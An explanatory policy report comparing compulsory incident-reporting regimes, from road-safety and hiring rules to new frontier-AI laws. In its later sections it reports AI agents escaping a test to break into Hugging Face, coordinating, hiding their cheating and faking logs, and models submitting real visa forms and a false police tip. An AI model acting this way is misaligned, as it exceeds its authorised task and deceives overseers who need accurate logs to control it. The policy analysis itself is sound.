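Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required crash reports for two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving, at least on some roads. "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control the speed but need an attentive driver. Earlier rules gave NHTSA little information about either. According to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, some manufacturers had to report deaths and injuries every quarter, but only after somebody had alleged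 a defect, and the reports didn't show which vehicles had automation.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user, or if an airbag went off. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away. Companies must report less serious crashes of these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeded $1,000, if the automated vehicle was the only one involved, or if it hit something.

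The reporting duty applies if the system was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company must still report a crash when the car handed back control at the last moment. Tesla uses five seconds when it counts crashes involving its Full Self-Driving software, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey. If a driver takes over ten seconds before a crash, the crash is therefore included in NHTSA's count but not in Tesla's.

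The five days start when a company has "notice" of a crash, which means information from any source, verified or not, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. Failing to report on time, fully or truthfully can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA expects around 9,100 initial crash reports a year, though it considers the driver-assistance part of that estimate somewhat high. The AIID had recorded about 1,600 incidents of all kinds in total by July 2026.

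### Why companies' totals can't be compared

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns users not to assume that its data represent all crashes. Companies differ in how much they can learn about crashes. Automated driving systems usually record a crash in detail, but most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and some can't send the manufacturer data on whether the system was on. The manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention the system.

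Suppose two carmakers each have 200 crashes a year that meet the reporting criteria. One company's cars transmit data after a crash, and the company reports 180. The other relies on complaints and reports 20. The company that knows less about its cars looks nine times safer, and it hasn't broken any rule, because it had no notice of the other 180 crashes.

The counts also lack a denominator, since companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have or how far these travel. An operator with 30 crashes in 2 million miles has a tenth as many crashes as one with 300 in 100 million miles, but five times the crash rate. When it first released the data, NHTSA said that manufacturers hold the fleet and mileage figures but don't report them. The agency can legally order companies to answer specific questions, so it could probably ask for these figures. For now, researchers have to estimate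 mileage from company announcements, as Mengesha and colleagues did with Waymo's.

The public sees less than NHTSA does because companies can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. An engineer at another company would probably want these three items. NHTSA publishes nearly everything else as the companies submitted it, including mistakes. Some companies have reported driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct this.

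### What the 2025 amendment removed

NHTSA relaxed its reporting rules from 16 June 2025. Companies used to have one day to report the worst crashes, and complained that staff had to be available at weekends and on holidays. NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days anyway, so it extended the deadline to five. It also stopped requiring reports of tow-aways involving driver assistance and of the most minor crashes of automated vehicles, and it no longer requires several companies to report the same crash. NHTSA estimates that these changes cut the yearly paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

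Most of these cuts removed little evidence, since duplicate reports had sometimes confused the agency's own staff. The end of "nil" reports, which companies had to file each month to confirm they had no crashes, is a bigger loss. A company with no crashes now files nothing, so an outsider can't tell it from one that failed to report its crashes. Under the old rule, the second company would have had to make a false statement to a federal agency.

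Halfway through 2025, the amendment also changed which crashes had to be reported. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that driverless cars had about 9.4 reported crashes per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. At the 2024 rate, the 187 million miles driven in 2025 would have produced about 1,760 reports instead of 1,021. If 60% of those miles came after the amendment, the new rules would have had to remove about 70% of the later reports to explain the whole gap. That seems too many, so the crash rate probably did fall, but perhaps by less than the reported rate.

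NHTSA issued the reporting order for three years. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, calls it the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind (IIHS, 2026).

### An incomplete report and a batch of late ones

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, part of General Motors, dragged a woman 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Cruise filed the one-day report that the rules then required, and a ten-day report on 11 October. According to the consent order that Cruise later agreed with NHTSA, neither report described what the car did after it first stopped, so neither disclosed the dragging. Cruise first reported the dragging on 3 November.

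NHTSA found the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise, according to SFist (2024), a San Francisco news site. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to submit a plan for improving its reports. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had already lost its California licence and recalled all 950 of its cars.

Compulsory reporting meant the crash was on record within days, but NHTSA learned the most important fact only because it could demand the evidence behind the report. An AIID editor who read the same account could not have obtained the video. The penalty was about 1% of today's maximum and small compared with the loss of the licence.

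The order covers only physical impacts, so it leaves out nearly all near misses. In a separate investigation of Cruise, NHTSA learned that 1,113 reports involved a conflict between a Cruise car and a pedestrian. Only five of these conflicts ended in a collision with the pedestrian. The other 1,108 would normally have fallen outside the order, although they could have helped show how the cars behaved around pedestrians.

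In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had submitted "several months or more" after the crashes. Tesla blamed a data collection fault that it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025), an insurance trade publication. The following month, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed 123 reports with potentially concerning delays.

The deadline runs from when Tesla received notice of a crash, not from the crash itself, so the length of the delay doesn't settle whether Tesla broke the rules. NHTSA therefore asked when Tesla first learned of each crash, which employee learned of it, and whether faulty parts in the cars had failed to transmit the data. It also asked for a list of any crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but Tesla had not passed on to the agency, because it had received allegations of such cases.

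It would have been hard to raise any of these questions using a voluntary database. An editor who receives a story long after the incident can't tell whether the company withheld it. NHTSA had the dates of each crash and each report, and it could order the company to explain the gap. However, anyone who charted recent Tesla crashes before the late reports arrived would have undercounted them.

### Medical devices

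American manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if one of their medical devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. Doctors and patients can report if they wish. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. It designed the reporting forms long before AI devices were common.

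Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 legally required reports about devices that use AI. In 108 of them (25%), the AI might have been involved in the problem. Another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell whether it was, which is the first thing an AI safety researcher needs to know.

Some failures of AI devices are unlikely to produce a report. If software for reading scans misses tumours slightly more often in one ethnic group, nobody will notice without comparing results across many patients. Manufacturers have to report what they learn about their devices, but they often don't see the later diagnoses that would reveal the error.

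### Hiring software

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Employers that rely heavily on automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city began to enforce the law in July 2023.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some probably used no software that it covers, and others could argue that their recruiters made the real decision. An outsider can't distinguish these employers from those that ignored the law, which is why the researchers call the result "null compliance".

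The published audits are also a biased sample. An employer with a good audit result loses nothing by publishing it, while one with a bad result has a reason to decide that its recruiters weren't relying on the software. Averaging the 18 audits might therefore make hiring software in New York look fairer than it is.

The city did little to test employers' judgements. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints was a weak method because rejected candidates rarely know that software played a part.

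### Governments reporting on themselves

A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated system that state agencies use or plan to use. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, such as decisions about housing, jobs, health care or criminal justice. The first inventory, California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), received replies from 198 of 204 agencies, and none of those 198 reported a high-risk system.

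This was hard to believe because, as the news organisation CalMatters (2025) pointed out, the corrections department gives most inmates a score for their risk of reoffending. In 2020 the employment department paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after software from Thomson Reuters scored their claims for fraud, and about 600,000 of the claims proved legitimate. The department refused to say whether it still used the software. Jonathan Porat, the technology department's chief technology officer, told CalMatters, "I only know what they report back up to us."

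The next inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use. Three are in prisons and parole, including COMPAS, a tool for assessing inmates. Two are at California State University, where they supervise online exams and look for AI-written essays. The sixth is the Thomson Reuters fraud software. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* reports that the state had used COMPAS for at least a decade, so the rise from zero to six mostly reflects changes in reporting rather than in use.

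The technology department attributes the longer list to closer questioning, but its own description of the process only partly supports this. Staff interviewed agencies that had reported a high-risk system, and six of those agencies then decided that their systems didn't meet the definition. One of them, the finance department, had listed AI that analyses legislation. The inventory describes no similar interviews with the agencies that answered "none", although those were the replies that had been wrong the year before. Interviewing only agencies that reported a system can remove entries from the list but can't add any. CalMatters had publicly questioned the recidivism scores and the fraud software in 2025, and that probably did at least as much as the department's questioning to get them listed.

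The law also exempts the Legislature, the courts and the University of California. Courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties have begun testing an AI tool that drafts orders, but because of the exemption the tool will not appear in the inventory. The technology department notes that the six areas named in the law don't include tax.

A compulsory entry can still contain facts that a volunteer would leave out. According to the prison entry on a second scoring tool, people with the highest score can't join certain programmes that prepare inmates for release, and the corrections department can't change an automated score, so anyone who disputes one has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. A vendor would have little reason to put either fact in the OECD's catalogue. But the agencies wrote their own entries, and the one for COMPAS lists six benefits and mentions validation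 studies without giving their results.

Other registers had similar gaps. The British government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public template for describing algorithms, compulsory for central departments in 2024. A parliamentary committee found only 33 published records from the whole public sector in January 2025. American federal agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI since an executive order of December 2020. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 20 of these inventories in 2023 and found that 15 were incomplete or inaccurate. Some listed systems that turned out not to be AI.

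### What aviation does about near misses

American aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, of any accident. Few serious accidents go unrecorded because wreckage is hard to hide, but a near miss leaves none. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never heard about it.

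The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the scheme in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report voluntarily to this Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA removes their names. If a pilot files a report within ten days of an unintentional violation, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. This promise, which excludes accidents and crimes, is a safe harbour, meaning that a report made in good faith won't count, or won't fully count, against the person who made it.

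NASA warns users that the reports "cannot be considered a measured random sample" of events. For example, it receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, and says these might be more than half of all such cases or only a small fraction. The safe harbour probably skews the collection too. A pilot who has strayed in full view of air traffic control has more to gain from filing within ten days than one who nearly made a mistake that nobody else could have noticed.

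The European Union combined compulsory and voluntary reporting in Regulation 376/2014. Pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and other named staff must report a long list of occurrences, including many that harmed nobody, within 72 hours. Their employers must also run a voluntary scheme for anything not on the list. The regulation protects staff from punishment for honest mistakes but not for wilful violations or gross negligence.

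### Does punishment silence people?

Defenders of safe harbours argue that people will stop reporting if a regulator, an employer or a court can use their reports against them. On this view, investigators then lose reports of near misses that could have warned them, and the industry becomes more dangerous while recording fewer incidents.

Some of the best-known evidence comes from Denmark, which in 2001 made incident reporting compulsory in aviation while promising confidentiality and immunity from punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Incidents themselves are unlikely to have increased that much. But the law introduced all three changes together, and the authorities publicised them, so the effect of immunity can't be separated out.

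HHS OIG's studies of American hospitals suggest that fear isn't always the main obstacle to reporting. Many events went unreported because staff hadn't regarded them as harm or as something they needed to report. A promise of immunity won't produce a report from a nurse who doesn't think anything went wrong.

Car companies also keep reporting to the regulator NHTSA, which offers them no immunity, uses the reports to look for defects, can order recalls and publishes most of what it receives. Even so, NHTSA says most companies contact it directly, outside the formal process, as soon as they learn of a particularly noteworthy crash. They have good reason to, because a serious crash also leaves police records, witnesses and injured people with lawyers.

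A numerical example can illustrate the difference between a crash and a near miss. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $2 million in bad publicity and lawsuits, and the penalty for hiding it is $10 million. For simplicity, assume the company cares only about money and would face no costs beyond the penalty if caught.

| | Crash on a public road | Break-in during a private AI test |
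|---|---|---|
| Cost of reporting | $2 million | $2 million |
| Penalty for hiding it | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance that the regulator finds out | 50% | 5% |
| Expected cost of hiding it | $5 million | $0.5 million |

The company reports the crash, since hiding it would cost more on average, but it hides the break-in. To get the break-in reported through punishment alone, the regulator would need a penalty above $40 million. It could also raise the chance of discovery through inspections, or bring the cost of reporting below $0.5 million with a safe harbour that keeps reports confidential or limits their use in court. Penalties therefore work best for events that other people can see, while safe harbours work best when only the reporter can see the event.

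Real companies have other motives. Anthropic, for example, disclosed its break-ins although no law required it to. A company can also avoid both costs by not looking for incidents, especially if the reporting deadline starts only when it discovers one. One way to counter that is to ask companies how they search for incidents, as NHTSA asked Tesla about crashes.

Besides money and blame, security concerns can make companies reluctant to report. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on input from 23 experts to work out what a report of an attack on an AI agent should contain. The experts warned that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers could target the reporting system itself. Pustozerova and colleagues also note that people haven't agreed on what such reports are for. A report meant to help other engineers should be as frank as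 possible, but the company's lawyers will first review one that may become evidence in a liability case.

Aviation's safe harbours mainly protect individual pilots, controllers and engineers, so they don't settle how much protection AI companies should get. Airlines must still report accidents, and victims can still sue them. The closest equivalent in AI would protect an engineer who reports that a model escaped from a test, but the company would still have to report the escape and pay for any damage. Protecting the company too might bring more incidents to light, but it could deprive victims of the evidence they need.

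### What a legal duty adds

The clearest gain from compulsory reporting is a list of who should have reported. California's technology department could name the six agencies that hadn't replied to its first survey, including the Secretary of State. NHTSA could write to Tesla about crashes missing from its reports because Tesla was on the list of companies required to report. New York, however, has no list of employers that use hiring software, so even a large search of company websites couldn't show how many were breaking the law.

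A penalty for not reporting helps only if somebody checks. California got replies from 97% of its agencies, but their total of zero was false, so a high response rate is weak evidence of accuracy. The error was discovered because journalists already knew about the systems. Cruise also replied but left out facts, which emerged because NHTSA could watch the video. Random checks of the agencies or companies that report nothing would be more dependable, but none of the AI regimes described here seems to rely on them.

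Compulsory reporting also misses what people haven't noticed and what the law's definitions exclude. A carmaker without data from its cars can honestly report few crashes, and a hospital can't report a bias it never measured. Where those reporting also interpret the definitions, as in California and New York, they can exclude a case without lying by reading the definitions narrowly. American companies' filings to the stock-market regulator have the same weakness, because each company judges which risks matter to investors.

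Trial registration partly avoids these problems because researchers must register before anyone knows the result. A register of AI systems could do the same if agencies had to list each system before using it. Agencies would have less to hide because nobody would yet know whether the system would fail, and a later search for harms could start from every listed system instead of only those that had made the news.

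## What do the new AI incident reporting laws capture, and what do they leave out?

Lawmakers have relied on incident reports rather than registers for the most powerful AI models. New laws require the few large companies that build these "frontier" models to tell a government office when something goes badly wrong. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The EU has its own rules in the AI Act.

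| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | A "critical safety incident", which in most cases means that somebody was hurt | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
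| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of models above set levels of computing power and money | Critical safety incidents, under a framework similar to California's | 72 hours | Only some events that show a much higher risk | Yearly reports from a state oversight office |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A "serious incident", such as a death | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not required | Nothing that the law requires |
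| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software | A "serious incident" | 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and damage to critical infrastructure | Not required | Nothing that the law requires |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, so its rules reach more models.

The two EU articles are at different stages. The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply on the same date, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, most now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products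 already covered by EU safety law apply from 2 August 2028.

The amendment postponed Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act, as Cuatrecasas explains. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it wasn't postponed directly. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 73 will therefore probably lead to few reports before December 2027. Until then, a European employer's hiring software could reject every applicant over fifty without triggering a report under that article.

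The amendment also centralised some supervision. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the American law firm Orrick, explains that the Commission's AI Office alone will supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, and will receive serious incident reports about them. This should make incidents easier to count, because one office will see cases that national authorities would otherwise have split.

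### Why OpenAI's break-in didn't count in California

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents found the message board they used to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the state's AI incident reports. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

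An event counts as a critical safety incident under *California SB 53* (2025) if it fits any one of the four parts of the law's definition. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

| Part of the definition | The Hugging Face incident | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt | No |
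| A "catastrophic risk" comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | The damage was far smaller | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Agents hid their cheating and faked parts of their activity logs | Arguable |

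The words "death or bodily injury" matter most. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* says they entered the bill late, through "the new amendments". If the third part had covered any loss of control, even without an injury, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report.

The incident comes closest to fitting the fourth part, the only one that doesn't require anyone to be harmed. SB 53's exclusion for tests is narrower than press accounts often state. It covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. If they also deceived OpenAI, the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, and the case depends on whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to get a better test score and did little damage, and a prosecutor could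 answer that hundreds of agents had worked together to attack an outside company and conceal it.

Snow gave his view 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the agents' behaviour, so he may not have known about the concealment. In September, after those reports came out, the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to force AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is a fair reading of the law's purpose, but the office was treating the event as a hacking case, and the fourth part is about whether a model deceived the company that was supposed to be watching it.

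Under SB 53, the developer first decides whether an incident qualifies for reporting. It must explain why a reported incident qualifies, but it sends nothing if it decides that an incident doesn't. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Any absence of reports at the emergency office is therefore as ambiguous as a missing hiring audit in New York, because it could mean that no incident qualified or that a developer failed to report one.

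### Why the EU got a report

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank Centre for the Governance of AI. Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required it to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, written for a company that sells AI training, doubts that the Act required the report.

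The Act's definition of a serious incident can be read to include or exclude a break-in at a site for sharing AI models. It covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in doesn't obviously fit any of these. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act, explicitly lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and gives companies five days to report them. A company that follows the code may therefore report an event that the Act's definition hardly covers. It is also debatable how far the reporting duty extends to a model that is still in testing.

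The EU's definition is also broader than California's because it covers indirect harm. If a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself and he does, the chatbot may have "indirectly" led to his death, so the event could be a serious incident in the EU. In California, a terrible answer doesn't obviously mean that the developer has lost control of the model, and one death is far below the 50 that the law treats as a catastrophe. (California regulates companion chatbots under separate legislation.) A difference in the number of reports between the two places would therefore mostly reflect their different definitions.

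A report also gives a regulator a reason to ask questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. However, GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

### What Washington demanded in October

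The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. On 9 October, the White House took its firmest position on incident reporting, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted visa applications and a false police tip. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's term for advanced AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

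The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, as Curi and colleagues noted. It also didn't define an incident. Read literally, a chatbot's wrong answer is an incident involving a model, and a company that reported every one would overwhelm the government with reports. In practice, each company will decide which events the government would want to know about.

The task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. She also reports that AI chief executives signed an accord in September that Trump called "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February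 2027, to settle its approach.

The day after the meeting, the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published much more precise guidance. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, the last three of which are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

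Its main contribution is two definitions. A "control incident" happens when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it. This includes incidents in development, testing or ordinary use, even if they affect no one outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

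The break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's victims would clearly be control incidents. Hoefer argues that the visa applications look like one too, because the model was told to use a practice form but submitted the real one. If a firewall had stopped the model before it reached the State Department's website, that would probably have been a near miss. These events could all qualify without injuring anyone.

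The federal definition of a control incident leaves out other harms. It excludes cases where an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page, because an attacker told it what to do, and cases where a fraudster uses a deepfake tool, because the tool does what its user wants. Counts of control incidents would therefore measure how often agents break their operators' limits, but would provide little information about most of the harms in the AI Incident Database (AIID).

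Even among incidents within scope, companies have a lot of discretion over which count as "significant". NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list a shared scoring system as future work. Suppose one developer counts every unauthorised connection to the internet, and another counts only those that reach somebody else's computer. The first could report fifty incidents and the second two, even if their agents behaved identically.

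NIST is still working on how companies should share such information. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

California's SB 53 could make voluntary federal guidance binding on companies that choose to follow it. The law allows the state's emergency office to recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules, provided that its standards are equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose the federal standard and then failed to meet it would violate Californian law. However, developers that choose the federal standard might report only to the federal government, because that standard doesn't have to require a report to California.

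SB 53 and the EU's rules on general-purpose models are already binding, and New York's law will be binding from January. The federal demand for immediate disclosure covers far more events than any of them, but compliance depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the White House.

### How a law selects its own evidence

AI incident reporting laws select cases by what a legislature considers serious rather than by what a journalist finds interesting. This is an improvement in one respect, because the selection rule is written down for anyone to read. But a researcher who counts the reports will still see a selected group of cases.

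SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, though it encourages developers to report incidents with smaller ones. A benefits-scoring model that wrongly causes a family to lose housing support is tiny by comparison, as are most voice-cloning tools. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of a memo from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that computing power is also a poor guide to the danger from agents, because what an agent can do also depends on its tools, where it runs and how much it does without supervision. They cite a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread.

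A law that only covers incidents causing injury will receive few reports, and a small count is a poor guide to whether the danger is changing. Suppose that AI agents escape their operators' control 100 times in one year and 200 times the next, and that one escape in a hundred injures somebody. The law would collect one report on average in the first year and two in the second. If injuries happen independently of each other, there is about a 39% chance that the second year's count will be no higher than the first's, and a 14% chance that the second year will have no reports at all. A law that also covered escapes without injuries would collect 100 reports and then 200, an increase very unlikely to happen by chance.

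The number of those extra reports would depend on how hard each company searched its transcripts. A law with a low threshold would therefore have to make companies report how much they searched as well as how many incidents they found.

SB 53 partly addresses the problem of companies that don't look for incidents. Every developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies critical safety incidents. A large developer that promised to search its logs and didn't would break the law. But each company decides what to promise, and the promise covers only incidents that meet the law's narrow definition.

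The deadline doesn't push companies to look for incidents either, because under the enacted text developers have 15 days from the day they discover one, though an analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as 15 days from the incident itself.

The exclusion for tests in SB 53 has a sensible purpose. Researchers deliberately try to provoke deception to study it, and a law that treated every successful experiment as an emergency would discourage them. But models also misbehave in tests of something else, which is how most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened. Whether a test was "designed to elicit" a behaviour depends on its designers' intentions, and the emergency office would have to rely on the company's account of them.

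*Open models.* When a company publishes a model's weights, anybody can run it on their own computers, and the company can't see what they do with it. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting duties should therefore extend along the whole supply chain, to the businesses that adapt and deploy models. SB 53 requires only developers to report, and only after they discover an incident. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers might have to report a lethal failure found in its logs. The developer of an open model might never hear of the same failure, so the open model would look safer in the incident reports.

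California's incident reports are exempt from its public records law. The state will publish a yearly summary from January 2027, but the information must be anonymised and aggregated. The state's emergency office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Only a few companies train models large enough for the law to cover, so a summary of one or two incidents will either be very vague or make it easy to guess the company.

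Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal that both developers and the public can use to report incidents. Public reports could catch some cases that developers miss or decline to report. But the office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, and its yearly summary covers only incidents it has reviewed. If staff are busy, public reports will be the first left out of the statistics.

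The law also gives the state few ways to detect a missing report. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that enforcement would have to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents too, but only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue face civil penalties for breaking the law. SB 53 does protect employees who speak up. Still, an AIID editor could have found the incidents that come to light through journalists anyway.

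### Proposals to widen the net

GovAI published seven recommendations in September 2026, aimed at both the American states and the EU:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
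6. Test safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second would have had the largest effect on the evidence from 2026, since it would have covered nearly every break-in that companies chose to disclose. The fifth, a rule about logs, may matter as much. Companies can't report facts that nobody recorded, and this is the only one of the seven that would create those records. It would reduce users' privacy, because preserving an AI system's conversations means preserving what users told it.

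Recommendation four would have helped Hugging Face, which had logged thousands of events but did not know whose agent had produced them. It would work best for companies that want to be identified. A criminal who runs an open model could probably remove any label, so a database that used these labels to trace incidents would overstate the share that involve well-behaved developers.

One objection to near-miss reporting is that it penalizes careful companies by making them look dangerous. The developer with the best monitoring would report the most near misses, much as the carmaker with the best data reports the most crashes. That is a good reason not to publish rankings by company, but a regulator that knows how each company searches for near misses could still learn from the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which drew on nine case studies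 from safety-critical industries, discusses mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels together. Aviation also combines the two, with compulsory reports of accidents and a protected scheme for most other events.

Matias and Zhang's proposals go further than GovAI's in that they would replace size thresholds with criteria based on an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it. Those criteria would fit the risk better, but companies would find it harder to tell whether the law applied to them. SB 53 requires the state to consider whether developers can know in advance that they are covered, and whether outsiders can check. Developers can readily tell whether they are covered when the threshold is a count of calculations, but a judgement about autonomy would be hard for them to predict and for outsiders to verify. Extending the reporting duty along the supply chain would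 also produce several reports of the same event, the problem that led the American road-safety regulator to stop asking several companies about one crash.

Their memo adds that reinforcement learning, the training method behind many recent models, rewards a model for results and can give it an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. A company's sincere report may then repeat its model's false account, as nearly happened when Anthropic took Claude's written belief that it was in a simulation at face value. Matias and Zhang also argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

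### OpenAI's narrower request

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's first attempt at an AI safety law, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. On 21 August 2026, the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

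The definition in OpenAI's request covers behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data. This would include the attack on Hugging Face and, because of the word "could", some failed attempts. It would be a large improvement on the current text because it would drop the requirement that somebody be injured.

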